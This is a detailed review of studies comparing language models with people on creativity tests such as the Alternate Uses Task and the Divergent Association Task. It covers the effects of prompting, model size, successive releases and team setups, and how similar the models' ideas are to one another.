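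The method raised originality from 2.91 to 3.77 and elaboration, or how detailed the answers are, from 4.36 to 4.97. The originality gain of 0.86 is large, about twice the chatbots' lead over the average person in Koivisto and Grassini's study, though the two scales may not be comparable. Some of that gain may come from the extra detail, because automatic scorers tend to rate detailed answers as more original.

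Park and colleagues developed the method for a text game in which models have to escape from difficult situations. In that game, it raised elaboration for all four models they tested, but it raised originality for two and lowered it for the other two. This also suggests that the method improves detail more reliably than originality.

In an earlier study from 2023 by Summers-Stay and colleagues, listed by Haase and colleagues, GPT-3 scored above people on the AUT when it brainstormed ideas and then selected among them. GPT-3 had scored below students in Stevenson and colleagues' study, which used a single step, so adding the selection step may raise scores considerably.

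#### Asking for probabilities

Verbalized sampling is a newer technique meant to stop a model from always giving its most likely answer. The user asks for several answers at once, each with a probability, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities.

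The technique seems to add little when the user would have asked for many answers anyway. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for all the answers, using questions that have many valid ones, and measured how many of those each method covered when the model could give up to 50 answers.

| Model | Plain request | Same request, with probabilities | Original wording of the technique |
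|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 89% | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 84% | 69% |

Adding probabilities made almost no difference to Llama and made GPT-4o worse. Both models did worse with the original wording than with the plain request. The researchers placed the original wording in the system message (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request).

These questions were not divergent thinking tests, but the result probably applies to the AUT and the DAT, because both already require a list in a single reply. The technique helps more when a user asks for one idea at a time in separate sessions.

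#### Changing the model itself

Researchers can also change a model's parameters instead of its instructions. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) describes a method of this kind that raised DAT scores. The researchers tried several configurations on each of six models, then ran the one with the largest significant DAT gain on two more tests, the AUT and a task in which the model invents new challenges. Choosing the best configuration this way tends to exaggerate the DAT gain, because the largest gain is often partly luck, so the other two tests are a fairer check of the method. Of the 720 human reviewers, 360 worked on the AUT.

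### Size

Zhuo and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether larger models are more creative. They gave the DAT 700 times to each of 35 models, which ranged from a version of Pythia with 14 million parameters to ERNIE 5 with 2.4 trillion.

Zhuo and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an average gain of 1.52 points, after adjusting for differences between model families. At that rate, going from 1 billion parameters to 1 trillion would add only about 4.6 points, less than the standard deviation of the human scores, which is 6.6.

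The gain also shrank as the models grew. When Zhuo and colleagues let the line bend, it fitted the scores better. For OpenAI's models, which serve as the reference family, the published equation is:

DAT score = 66.80 + 11.37 × L − 2.87 × L²

Here L is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters in billions, so it is 1 for 10 billion and 2 for 100 billion. A model with 10 billion parameters would score 66.80 + 11.37 − 2.87, or 75.3. The table gives the results for other sizes.

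| Parameters | L | Score from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 66.8 |
| 10 billion | 1 | 75.3 |
| 100 billion | 2 | 78.1 |
| 1 trillion | 3 | 75.1 |

The first tenfold increase in parameters adds 8.5 points and the second adds 2.8, but the third subtracts 3. The curve peaks at about 96 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues describe diminishing returns and don't claim that the largest models get worse. This is sensible, because an equation of this form always turns down somewhere, even if the real scores only level off. Only five of the models have a trillion parameters or more, so there is little evidence about scores at that size.

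Zhuo and colleagues also had to assume sizes for seven models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose them. They used existing estimates, which put GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1 trillion parameters each and GPT-4.1 at 600 billion, and they warn that these figures are only approximate. Returns still diminished when they left out both companies' models, so the main finding doesn't depend on these estimates, though the exact position of the peak might.

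Zhuo and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one average per model. The study has about 24,500 answers but only 35 models, and the 700 answers from each model add no information about size beyond their average. Treating every answer as separate evidence therefore makes the results look more certain than they are. The pattern also held at lower and higher temperatures, where the gain per tenfold increase in size was larger, at 2.58 and 3.04 points.

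Zhuo and colleagues scored all ten words, so a model whose words get weaker near the end of its list loses points it would normally keep. The effect is probably small, since Chen and Ding found that scores were stable when they used more than seven words.

A model's family mattered more than its size. At the same number of parameters, Mistral's models scored about 7 points above OpenAI's and 12 above Qwen's. By the straight-line estimate, a model would have to be more than ten thousand times larger to gain 7 points. Training data and methods probably account for much of the difference between families, though the study was not designed to separate their effects. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had also found that Vicuna, a small open model, outscored some much larger ones.

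Zhuo and colleagues offer three explanations for the diminishing returns, without testing them:

- Developers may be running out of new public text to train on.
- Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each task, so the total overstates how much of the model is at work.
- Companies train large models extensively on human feedback after the main training, which may influence their answers.

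Zhuo and colleagues also had the same models write plot summaries for 250 real films from the title and release year, and measured how far apart in meaning the words of each summary were. The gains again shrank as the models got larger. But the films were real, so some of the models may have reproduced summaries from their training data.

### Newer releases

In early 2025, Haase and colleagues tested whether scores rise steadily from one release of a company's models to the next. They used each company's default settings and asked for up to 100 uses per object on the AUT. They scored the AUT answers with OCSAI and converted the scores on both tests into percentiles of human scores.

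The table shows results for the prompts that Haase and colleagues used in their main analysis. These are the DAT prompt that names the test and the AUT prompt that allows silly ideas.

| Model | Average DAT percentile | DAT lists below the average person | Average AUT percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 0% | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 4% | 70 |
| Grok beta | 82 | 4% | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 6% | 69 |
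| Gemini Pro | 78 | 11% | 66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 6% | 69 |
| Grok 2 | 74 | 3% | 74 |
| Mistral Nemo | 49 | 45% | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47 | 56% | 71 |
| Phi-4 | 46 | 61% | 73 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 46 | 66% | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 67% | 78 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 86% | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 23 | 88% | 72 |

The two tests rank the models very differently. GPT-4o and o3-mini came first and second on the AUT but 12th and 13th on the DAT. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between average scores on the two tests is about −0.5, so models that did well on one test tended to do worse on the other. People's scores on the two tests have a weak positive correlation. The negative correlation among models could be due to chance because there are so few of them, but there is no sign here of a general ability that both tests measure.

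Models also differed much less on the AUT than on the DAT, with AUT averages ranging from the 66th to the 78th percentile. Haase and colleagues suggest that the AUT may be common in training data, which would raise every model's score by a similar amount.

#### GPT-4 and its successors

On the DAT, OpenAI's newer models did worse than GPT-4 had in 2023. GPT-4 averaged the 83rd percentile in Cropley's study and scored 84.6 in Hubert and colleagues' study, while GPT-4o averaged the 43rd percentile and a score of 77.3. The drop of about 7 points is larger than the usual standard deviation among people. Haase and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a later version of GPT-4, but it is a separate model, so the comparison shows that OpenAI replaced a model with a lower-scoring one, not that a single model got worse over time.

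GPT-4.5 scored at the 75th percentile, recovering most of the loss. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also found no consistent improvement across successive versions of GPT-4. They suggest that OpenAI may have made GPT-4-turbo cheaper and more efficient, with more repetitive answers as a result.

The AUT results are less clear. GPT-4's answers for five objects had an average originality of 3.22 in March 2023, and the comparable figure in 2025 was 3.67. That 0.45-point increase is large on this scale, but it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059) in a test based on very few scores. Haase and colleagues conclude that models had not become more creative. The data are also compatible with a real improvement on the AUT, and the study was too small to tell which is right.

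#### How much one model varies

The same model can give very different answers to the same prompt. Across all 14 models, individual DAT lists ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th. Gemini Pro averaged the 78th percentile, but about one in nine of its lists scored below the average person's.

Ranking models on a single attempt is risky because scores vary between attempts. Claude 3.7 averaged the 82nd percentile and GPT-4.5 the 75th, each with a standard deviation of about 13 percentile points. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a random list from GPT-4.5 would beat a random list from Claude 3.7 about 35% of the time.

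#### The 0.28% figure

On the AUT, only 3 of 1,061 model responses (0.28%) reached the level of the top 10% of people. Haase and colleagues calculate from these percentages that people are about 36 times as likely to produce such a response.

This figure probably exaggerates the gap. The 1,061 responses can't be single ideas, because one model that gave 100 uses for each of the study's 16 objects would already have produced 1,600. They appear to be the scores of whole lists, and averaging over a long list pulls its score towards the middle. If the originality of single ideas had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the average of seven ideas, about what a person gave per object in the human sample, would have a standard deviation of about 0.26 points (0.7 divided by the square root of 7). For the average of 100 ideas, it would be 0.07. A model's long list would hardly ever score very high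 or very low, even if some of its ideas were excellent.

The human benchmark came from Hubert and colleagues' 151 participants, who thought of uses only for a fork and a rope, while the models answered for 16 objects. The choice of object can change scores considerably, so the percentiles are also only approximate. The 0.28% figure shows that a model's typical list rarely reaches the top tenth of people, but it doesn't show how often a single idea does.

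#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should give them a chance to reject obvious ideas, but this hasn't helped much on the DAT. Haase and colleagues tested three reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 70B, o3-mini and the small DeepSeek model, and all three scored below the average person. In *CREATE* (2026), GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.82 on the DAT over 50 samples (82 on the usual scale), and GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 0.84 (84). The gap is smaller than the margin given for GPT-5-mini.

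All four reasoning models are smaller versions of larger systems, so their size may have held them back. Reasoning may also suit some tasks better than others. It didn't hurt o3-mini on the AUT, where the model came second. It made a large difference on the benchmark of scientific ideas in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), where GPT-4o scored about 10, OpenAI's o3 reasoning models scored about 25, and versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reason at length scored between 31 and 35. Scores rose with the amount of reasoning a model actually did, though the gains eventually shrank.

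#### Models released in 2026

Few scores have been published for recent models. The main source for the DAT is Zhuo and colleagues' study, which includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its published equation gives averages for model families, not individual models. Kimi 2.6 is the exception because it is the only model in its family. Its average works out at about 83.5, compared with 80.9 for people, which would put it ahead of roughly 65% of them if human scores follow a bell curve. At its best setting, GPT-4 scored higher than 72% of Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' volunteers, though the two studies used different samples and scoring methods.

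The newest model compared directly with people on the AUT is GPT-5-mini, from 2025. *CREATE* tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on its own test of association. No published AUT or DAT comparison with people seems to cover models released since the summer of 2026. Scores have not risen steadily from one release to the next, so older results are a poor guide to how those models would do.

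## Do the most creative people still outscore the models?

On the standard tests, people still mostly get the highest scores, but by a smaller margin than titles such as *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence* suggest. Part of the gap comes from how researchers pick out the most creative people, and part from comparing a crowd of people with a single model. In the largest comparison on practical problems, where an idea has to be useful as well as unusual, the best ideas from teams of language models were well ahead of the best from teams of people (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*).

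### Three meanings of "the best humans win"

Researchers use similar words for three different findings:

- Best against best: the highest-scoring person beats the highest-scoring model answer.
- Top group against average: the top half, quarter or tenth of people have a higher average than the model.
- Reaching the top tenth: few of the model's answers score as high as the top tenth of people's.

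A model can score within the top tenth of people on every answer and still score below that group's average and below the best person. This would happen if the top tenth started at a score of 89 on the DAT and averaged 92, and the model scored 90 every time.

The table sorts the main results by the kind of comparison.

| Comparison | Study and test | Result | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against best | Haase and Hanel, AUT | On average, 9.4 people in 100 had a better list than the best chatbot | A minority of people |
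| Best against best | Koivisto and Grassini, AUT | Best person ahead on semantic distance, best chatbot session ahead on human ratings | Neither |
| Best against best | Grassini and Koivisto, ambiguous shapes | Best person ahead on rated creativity and on flexibility | People |
| Best against best | Wang and colleagues, DAT | People had the highest scores | People |
| Best against best | Hu and colleagues, practical problems | Best model idea 0.77, best human idea 0.48 | Models |
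| Top group against average | Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, DAT | Top half, quarter and tenth of people all averaged more than any model | People |
| Top group against average | Domanti and colleagues, AUT | More creative half of students 2.11, GPT-4o 1.99 | People |
| Top group against average | Guzik and colleagues, Torrance Tests | All eight GPT-4 attempts at the 99th percentile for originality | GPT-4, or level |
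| Reaching the top tenth | Haase and colleagues, AUT | 0.28% of model responses did so | People |
| Reaching the top tenth | Hu and colleagues, practical problems | Nearly half of model ideas beat the score that only 5% of human ideas passed | Models |

The Torrance result is the main exception among the standard tests. In Freethink's *GPT-4 scores in the top 1% of test-takers for creative thinking*, one of the researchers described it as AI "meeting or exceeding the human ability for original thinking". A model that scores in the top 1% every time would outscore most of the top 10% of people, but part of GPT-4's score comes from its longer lists.

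### The ambiguous shapes

Grassini and Koivisto ran the cleanest comparison of top human and model scores, because both sides had almost the same number of attempts. They used the Figural Interpretation Quest, which asks for two interpretations of each shape. In October 2023, they showed GPT-4 four of the shapes in each of 247 sessions.

Of the 256 people who passed the attention checks, the researchers excluded those who had left answers blank or written long ones, and one whose answers the software could not score, which left 246. These seem to be the same volunteers who took the AUT in Koivisto and Grassini's study, since the two papers report identical figures for age, sex and country and cite the same registration. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence about how good the best people are.

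The instructions were the same for people and GPT-4 except in two ways. Only people saw an example shape first, and the researchers told GPT-4 to answer in one, two or three words, in roughly the proportions that people had used. Eleven blind raters scored each interpretation's creativity from 0 to 2, and the researchers measured flexibility as the semantic distance between the two interpretations.

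| | Rated creativity: people | Rated creativity: GPT-4 | Flexibility: people | Flexibility: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Highest score | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| People above the best GPT-4 session | 3 (1.2%) | – | 13 (5.3%) | – |

The best people led on both measures, but for different reasons. On rated creativity, people's scores were as spread out as GPT-4's but higher throughout. On flexibility, GPT-4 had the higher average, but people's scores varied nearly three times as much. One of the weakest human answers, "necklace" and "bracelet", scored 0.37, and one of the strongest, "screaming hooded figure" and "lake with island", scored 1.06. GPT-4's weak answers scored much higher than people's ("bean" and "ladle", 0.77), while its strong ones scored about the same ("music note" and "water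 droplet", 1.05).

Huang and colleagues summarise the study as showing that AI excels in average performance and people excel in peak performance. That fits the flexibility scores, but on the creativity ratings people had the higher average as well as the higher peak.

The size of people's lead over GPT-4 depended heavily on the shape. People's average rating was higher by 0.09 on the first shape, 0.11 on the second and 0.27 on the fourth, while GPT-4's was higher by 0.03 on the third. Without the fourth shape, people's overall lead would be about half as large. The raters agreed most on the fourth shape and least on the third, so the only result in GPT-4's favor is also the least reliable.

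Repetition may also have lowered GPT-4's ratings. Its sessions produced 385 different interpretations, against 794 from people. The raters worked through long lists of answers to the same shape, and Grassini and Koivisto suggest that they may have found rarer answers more creative. An interpretation probably seems less clever the twentieth time a rater reads it. If so, some of the human lead reflects similarity between GPT-4's sessions and is weak evidence of how creative any one session was.

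GPT-4 had also only just begun to accept images, so it may have scored poorly because it misread the shapes. Later models might do better.

A newer study of visual creativity had a similar result, though it tested an image generator, not a language model. According to the Computer Vision Center's *Human creativity still surpasses “creative” generative AI, according to recent research* (2026), the researchers trained the generator on the participants' own drawings. A group of people and two AI systems then rated the human and AI images, and all of them judged the human drawings more creative.

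### What it takes to beat the top half of people

In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, no model reached the average score of the top half of people on the DAT, but at least one did as well as or better than half of all people.

Their paper does not give the average human score or its standard deviation, but Zhuo and colleagues' human sample, with an average of 80.86 and a standard deviation of 6.58, can stand in for it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average of a top group is:

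group average = 80.86 + 6.58 × (height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off ÷ share of people in the group)

The top half starts at the overall average, where the standard normal curve has a height of 0.399. Dividing that by 0.5, the share of scores in the top half, gives 0.798, so the estimated average for the top half is 80.86 + 6.58 × 0.798 = 86.1.

| Group | Lowest score in the group | Average score | Percentile of that average |
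|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 80.9 | 86.1 | 79th |
| Top 25% | 85.3 | 89.2 | 90th |
| Top 10% | 89.3 | 92.4 | 96th |

A model has to beat 79% of all people to match the average of the top half, because the highest scorers pull that average up. GPT-4 at its best setting beat 72%, which corresponds to a score of about 84.7 on this curve. It would outscore 44% of the people in the top half but fall 1.4 points below the group's average.

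By the same reasoning, Chen and Ding's single GPT-4 list, which beat 96.1% of people, matches even the average of the top tenth.

#### Why high scorers drop on a second attempt

People chosen for a high score on one test tend to score lower if they take it again, an effect called regression to the mean. A DAT score depends partly on the person and partly on which words came to mind that day. The top tenth therefore includes some very creative people and some fairly creative people who had a good day, and the second group will probably score lower next time.

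The test's reliability determines the size of the drop. If *r* is the correlation between two sittings, the expected average on the second is:

retest average = 80.86 + *r* × (first average − 80.86)

With the DAT's retest correlation of 0.73, the top half's average falls to 80.86 + 0.73 × 5.25 = 84.7. That correlation comes from only fifty people, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.57 and 0.84, and the table also shows those values.

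| Group | First attempt | Retest, *r* = 0.57 | Retest, *r* = 0.73 | Retest, *r* = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 86.1 | 83.9 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| Top 25% | 89.2 | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| Top 10% | 92.4 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 90.6 |

If test and retest scores correlate at 0.73, the top half's average on a retest equals the score of a model that beats 72% of people. GPT-4's deficit against the top half could therefore come entirely from how the group was chosen. The top quarter and top tenth would still be ahead by 2.3 and 4.6 points, but selection accounts for about half of the original gap for the top quarter and two-fifths for the top tenth. These figures assume that people do not improve with practice. If they do, their retest scores would fall less.

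The same problem affects Domanti and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with the more creative half of their students. A better design would choose the creative people with a different test, or in an earlier session, and then compare them with the model. None of the comparisons in the table above used this design.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues suggest that their top group may include writers, poets and editors, but acknowledge that they had no data on occupations. They still conclude that fears of AI replacing creative professionals are premature. A 90-second test of people whose occupations are unknown is weak support for that conclusion.

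### One model against a crowd

A second mismatch is that each model's score was an average over 500 answers, while each person took the test once. Averaging evens out a model's lucky and unlucky lists, but the top groups' scores still include any luck those people had on their one attempt.

Scores from repeated sessions with a model vary about as much as one person's scores across repeated attempts, and about half as much as scores from different people. Scores from different people have a standard deviation of 6.58 points. With a retest correlation of 0.73, one person's scores should have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points across attempts (6.58 × √0.27). Haase and colleagues report standard deviations of 3.05 for GPT-4's sessions in Hubert and colleagues' study and 2.92 for GPT-4o's in their own.

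A model's average should therefore be compared with each person's average over many attempts. By this estimate, about 25% of people have a long-run average above 84.7, slightly fewer than the 28% who score above it in a single attempt.

A model's best answer out of several should be compared with the best from the same number of people. The table shows the expected results for a model that averages 84.7 with a standard deviation of 3. The last column shows the results for one average person who takes the test repeatedly.

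| Attempts | Best of the model's lists | Best of that many different people | Best of one average person's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| 10 | 89.3 | 91.0 | 86.1 |
| 100 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 89.4 |
| 500 | 93.8 | 100.8 | 91.2 |

The model beats the average person at any number of attempts, but a group of different people overtakes it at about five, because people differ from one another far more than the model's answers do. The figures for 500 people are probably too high, since hardly anyone passes 100 on the real test, but the pattern matches what researchers have found. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, a version of Wang and colleagues' paper, concludes that humans "collectively possess more creative brilliance". That advantage belongs to a large and varied group, and most individuals in it score below the best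 models.

How often a model reaches the top tenth of human scores also depends on its average score and how much its scores vary. On the DAT, Haase and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 averaged the 82nd percentile, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentile points. This implies that roughly one in six of its lists reached the human top tenth, compared with one in ten people by definition. Their 0.28% figure for the AUT appears to apply to whole lists, not single ideas. The claim that models rarely reach the top tenth is therefore not true in general, though the best models' DAT results might look weaker against a higher-scoring human sample.

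### Model teams against human teams

Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the most creative people do not outscore the models. They compared 4,541 ideas from teams of language models with 341 from teams of people, on six problems. Two concerned society (plastic waste and unequal education) and two concerned business (fragile supply chains and employees who quit). The other two were invented, partly so that the models could not have memorised solutions. In one, a new disease spreads when people say the word "sorry", and in the other, a study finds that singing in the shower for 20 minutes is good for health.

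The model teams had three or six members, each a separate copy of a model. Some teams used only GPT-4.1 or only OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and others mixed o3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers tried 71 combinations of team size, assigned personalities and discussion rules. In one of the most successful arrangements for GPT-4.1, a member proposed a new idea in each round, all the members rated it against the earlier ones, and the highest-rated idea went forward.

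GPT-4.1 first rewrote all the ideas in the same plain style to hide their origin. Five trained judges then scored each idea for novelty and for usefulness. They agreed well, with an average agreement index of 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness. The researchers rescaled both scores from 0 to 1 within each problem and multiplied them to get a creativity score.

| | Model teams | Human teams |
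|---|---|---|
| Average creativity | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Average novelty | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average usefulness | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Score that the top 5% of ideas passed | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Average of the top 5% of ideas | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Best single idea | 0.77 | 0.48 |

Teams of models scored much higher than human teams on average creativity (Cohen's d = 1.50) and led on all six problems. Their whole advantage came from novelty, as usefulness scores were almost equal. The best model idea, a language-learning tool that turns vocabulary into songs for the shower and corrects the singer's pronunciation, scored 58% higher than the best human idea. Single models also scored far above the human teams, averaging between 0.25 and 0.31.

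#### Who the human teams were

The human teams were not a sample of especially creative people. Hu and colleagues recruited 462 people through university mailing lists and a Cambridge business school's participant pool and paid them £15 each for about an hour. Just over half were students, and 18% were unemployed and looking for work. Their average age was 28, and most had or were studying for a postgraduate degree. They worked in 114 teams of three or six, and each team had up to 12 minutes per problem to agree on one idea.

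This is a reasonable sample of educated young adults, so the result is strong evidence about ordinary teams but much weaker evidence about the most creative people or specialists. A supply chain manager, for example, would presumably have better ideas about supply chains than three students given 12 minutes.

Group discussion may also have held people back. In Hu and colleagues' data, teams of six did slightly worse than teams of three, though the difference was not significant. Researchers have long known that people in groups lose ideas while waiting to speak or trying to agree. No one in the study worked alone, so it cannot show how good the best individual's idea would have been.

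#### The effect of unequal numbers

The models submitted 13 times as many ideas as the people, which gave them more chances to produce an outstanding one. We can roughly estimate how much this helped by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The model ideas had an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the best of 4,541 should score about 0.66, and the best of 341 about 0.59. The human ideas had an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so the best of 341 should score about 0.41.

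Having more ideas raised the models' best score by an estimated 0.07, roughly a quarter of the gap between the models' best idea and people's. This estimate is approximate because the best ideas on both sides scored higher than a bell curve predicts, but the models would very probably have had the top-scoring idea with equal numbers too. They also led by 0.16 on the average score of each side's top 5% of ideas, which barely depends on the number of ideas.

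#### Novel or useful, but seldom both

More human ideas ranked among the best than the creativity scores suggest. Hu and colleagues listed the ten best ideas for each problem, 60 in all. People supplied about 7% of all the ideas, so a proportional share of the list would be about four. The table compares this with the number of human ideas that made the list.

| Ranked by | Places for human ideas | Places for model ideas |
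|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Novelty alone | 12 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Usefulness alone | 15 of 60 | 45 of 60 |

About 3.5% of human ideas made the novelty list, compared with 1% of model ideas, even though human ideas were far less novel on average. The DAT and the flexibility scores on the shapes task showed the same pattern: people had a lower average but a wider spread. People did worse on overall creativity because their most novel ideas were seldom useful. Multiplying novelty by usefulness gives 0.18 for an idea that scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.2 for usefulness, but 0.25 for an idea that scores 0.5 on both.

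The models still led in average creativity by 1.37 standard deviations when the researchers added the scores instead of multiplying them. Multiplying does affect the comparison of the best ideas, where the winner depends on whether an idea has to be useful. The AUT and the DAT give usefulness little or no weight.

#### Doubts about the comparison

The rewriting step may have favoured the models. Hu and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to shorten long ideas to under 100 words but to keep short ones at about their original length. If the model teams wrote more, as chatbots usually do, their ideas could still have been more detailed after rewriting. Many of the top-rated ideas have several features. One idea for addressing unequal education combines glowing arrows, Braille, radio lessons powered by footsteps and cash rewards for quiz answers. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models being tested, and it could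 have removed whatever was odd or funny in the human ideas. Hu and colleagues do not report testing whether the judges would have preferred the same ideas in their original wording.

The novelty scores also measured how original each idea was compared with the other submissions, not with ideas in the wider world. For example, the second-best idea overall was to turn plastic waste into paving tiles that generate electricity from footsteps, although companies already sell power-generating floors.

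Hu and colleagues suggest that their result differs from earlier ones because their problems needed solutions that were both new and useful, human judges replaced automatic distance scores, and the models were newer. The type of problem is the most convincing reason. Human judging cannot be the whole explanation, because human judges also rated the shapes task, where people did better than the models. Newer models cannot be the whole explanation either, because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues included models released up to June 2025, and the top half of people still outscored all of them on the DAT.

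### Which version of the gap survives

The best-supported claim is that, on short tests that reward novelty alone, a large, varied group of people will produce higher top scores than the same number of answers from one model. There is also good evidence that a sizeable minority of people, perhaps a quarter, would outscore a model of GPT-4's standard on the DAT over repeated attempts. The evidence that the top half of people beat every model is much weaker, because their advantage may disappear when they retake the test.

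These studies don't show that the best human ideas are better in general. When ideas also had to be useful, the models beat ordinary teams both on average and when only the best ideas were compared. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with people chosen beforehand for their creativity. All the language models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so an even smaller minority of people may be able to beat the newest ones.

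## Are the models' ideas as varied as those of a group of people?

No, ideas from different models, or from repeated sessions with one model, resemble one another much more than ideas from different people do. This is true even when the models' answers score as high on originality as a typical person's. A team that wants a wide range of ideas will notice the similarity, though someone who needs only one good idea may not. The effect could be large when millions of people ask similar models similar questions.

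### How a hundred original answers can be one idea

Originality scores do not usually compare a model's answer with that model's other answers. If a hundred chatbot sessions each gave one use for a brick, and all of them suggested some version of grinding it up to make pigment, every session would score well because that is far from what people normally do with bricks. A hundred people would mostly give more ordinary uses, but many different ones. The table shows three chatbot answers and three human answers, with made-up distances.

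| Source | Answers | Average distance from "brick" | Average distance between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sessions | Grind it into red pigment; crush it to make paint; powder it to dye cloth | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Three people | Doorstop; bed warmer; drum | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The sessions win on originality, although they have had only one idea between them.

Scoring answers by rarity has the same weakness if researchers count only people's answers, because all hundred sessions would earn full marks for the pigment idea. If they counted the people's and the sessions' answers together, that idea would make up about half of the total and earn nothing.

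Researchers therefore measure homogeneity separately, usually by the average semantic distance between different participants' answers (last column). A lower figure means the answers are more alike.

### Different companies, similar answers

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested whether people can get different ideas by switching to another company's model. If they can, one model repeating itself is a minor problem. The study gave three tests to 22 models and to 102 people from Prolific. Its main comparison used seven of the models, each from a different developer, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. The tests were the DAT, the AUT (with five objects) and Forward Flow, in which the test-taker starts from a word such as "candle" and keeps writing down the next word that comes to mind.

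To measure variety, Wenger and Kenett joined all of a participant's answers to a prompt into one text, converted it into a vector, and measured the distance between each pair of participants' vectors. Originality is scored differently on each test, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Distance between participants: models | Distance between participants: people |
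|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| DAT | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On the AUT, the models and people differed by only 0.1 standard deviations in originality, but the models' ideas were less varied by 2.2 standard deviations. Using models from different companies seems to add very little variety. In a further test with ten objects, the average distance was 0.441 between five versions of Llama and 0.445 between models from different companies.

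The statistical tests make the result look more certain than it is, because the seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. The comparison is also weaker because Wenger and Kenett asked people for "creative uses" but asked the models only for uses.

Wenger and Kenett partly checked whether the instructions mattered by changing the models' system message. Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising them $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between them from 0.459 to 0.576. That closes about 40% of the gap with people, which is more than the word "slightly" in their summary suggests. But a message asking for bland, soulless answers also raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from any change to the default message.

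The format of the answers also affects the gap between models and people. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses in *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (*PNAS Nexus*, March 2026), the models were 0.708 apart and people 0.850, so the gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.14. Perhaps half of the original gap therefore came from the phrasing and layout of the lists. The remaining gap is still large, at 1.1 standard deviations.

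### Are newer models more alike?

Wenger also worked on a follow-up that looked for a trend over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, August 2026) covers 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The newest include Claude Fable 5. Each model answered the AUT for ten objects, with instructions to be as original and unexpected as possible. It also answered 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat100, a collection of requests that real users had made to chatbots.

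The models were released in 27 different months, which Patel and colleagues divided chronologically into nine groups of three. Within each group, they measured the distance between the answers of every pair of models from different providers, using the same kind of sentence vectors as Wenger and Kenett. They fitted a straight line to these distances to see whether the distances rose or fell over time.

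| Prompts | Pairs of models | Average distance, earliest group | Average distance, latest group | Change per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | 273 | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.014 |
| Infinity-Chat100 | 268 | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.002 |

On the AUT, the line falls by about 0.11 over the whole period. The decline on users' requests is much smaller and comes mostly from models released since 2025.

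Some providers have many more models in the sample than others, which could distort the trend. Patel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time drawing one model at random from each provider in each group. The trend line sloped downwards every time, for both sets of prompts.

Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model for each prompt, at a temperature of 1, so a second run would have given somewhat different answers. Averaging over ten objects and about 30 pairs per group should even out most of that randomness. The bigger problem is that single answers can't show how much one model's answers vary between runs. If two sessions of the same model also gave answers about 0.40 apart, the newest models from rival companies would be practically interchangeable on this test.

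The early groups contain few models, yet they have the most influence on the line. The groups also cover unequal stretches of time, because companies released models less often in 2023, so the slope isn't a rate per year. Patel and colleagues also did not control for answer length. Wenger and Kenett had found that a prompt that drew longer answers from the models also made the answers more alike (0.427 compared with 0.459), so the distances would fall somewhat if newer models simply write more.

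Patel and colleagues did not score how original the answers were, so their data don't establish their conclusion that models may be becoming less creative. Models could become more alike while each improves, for example if they all learned to avoid the same dull answers.

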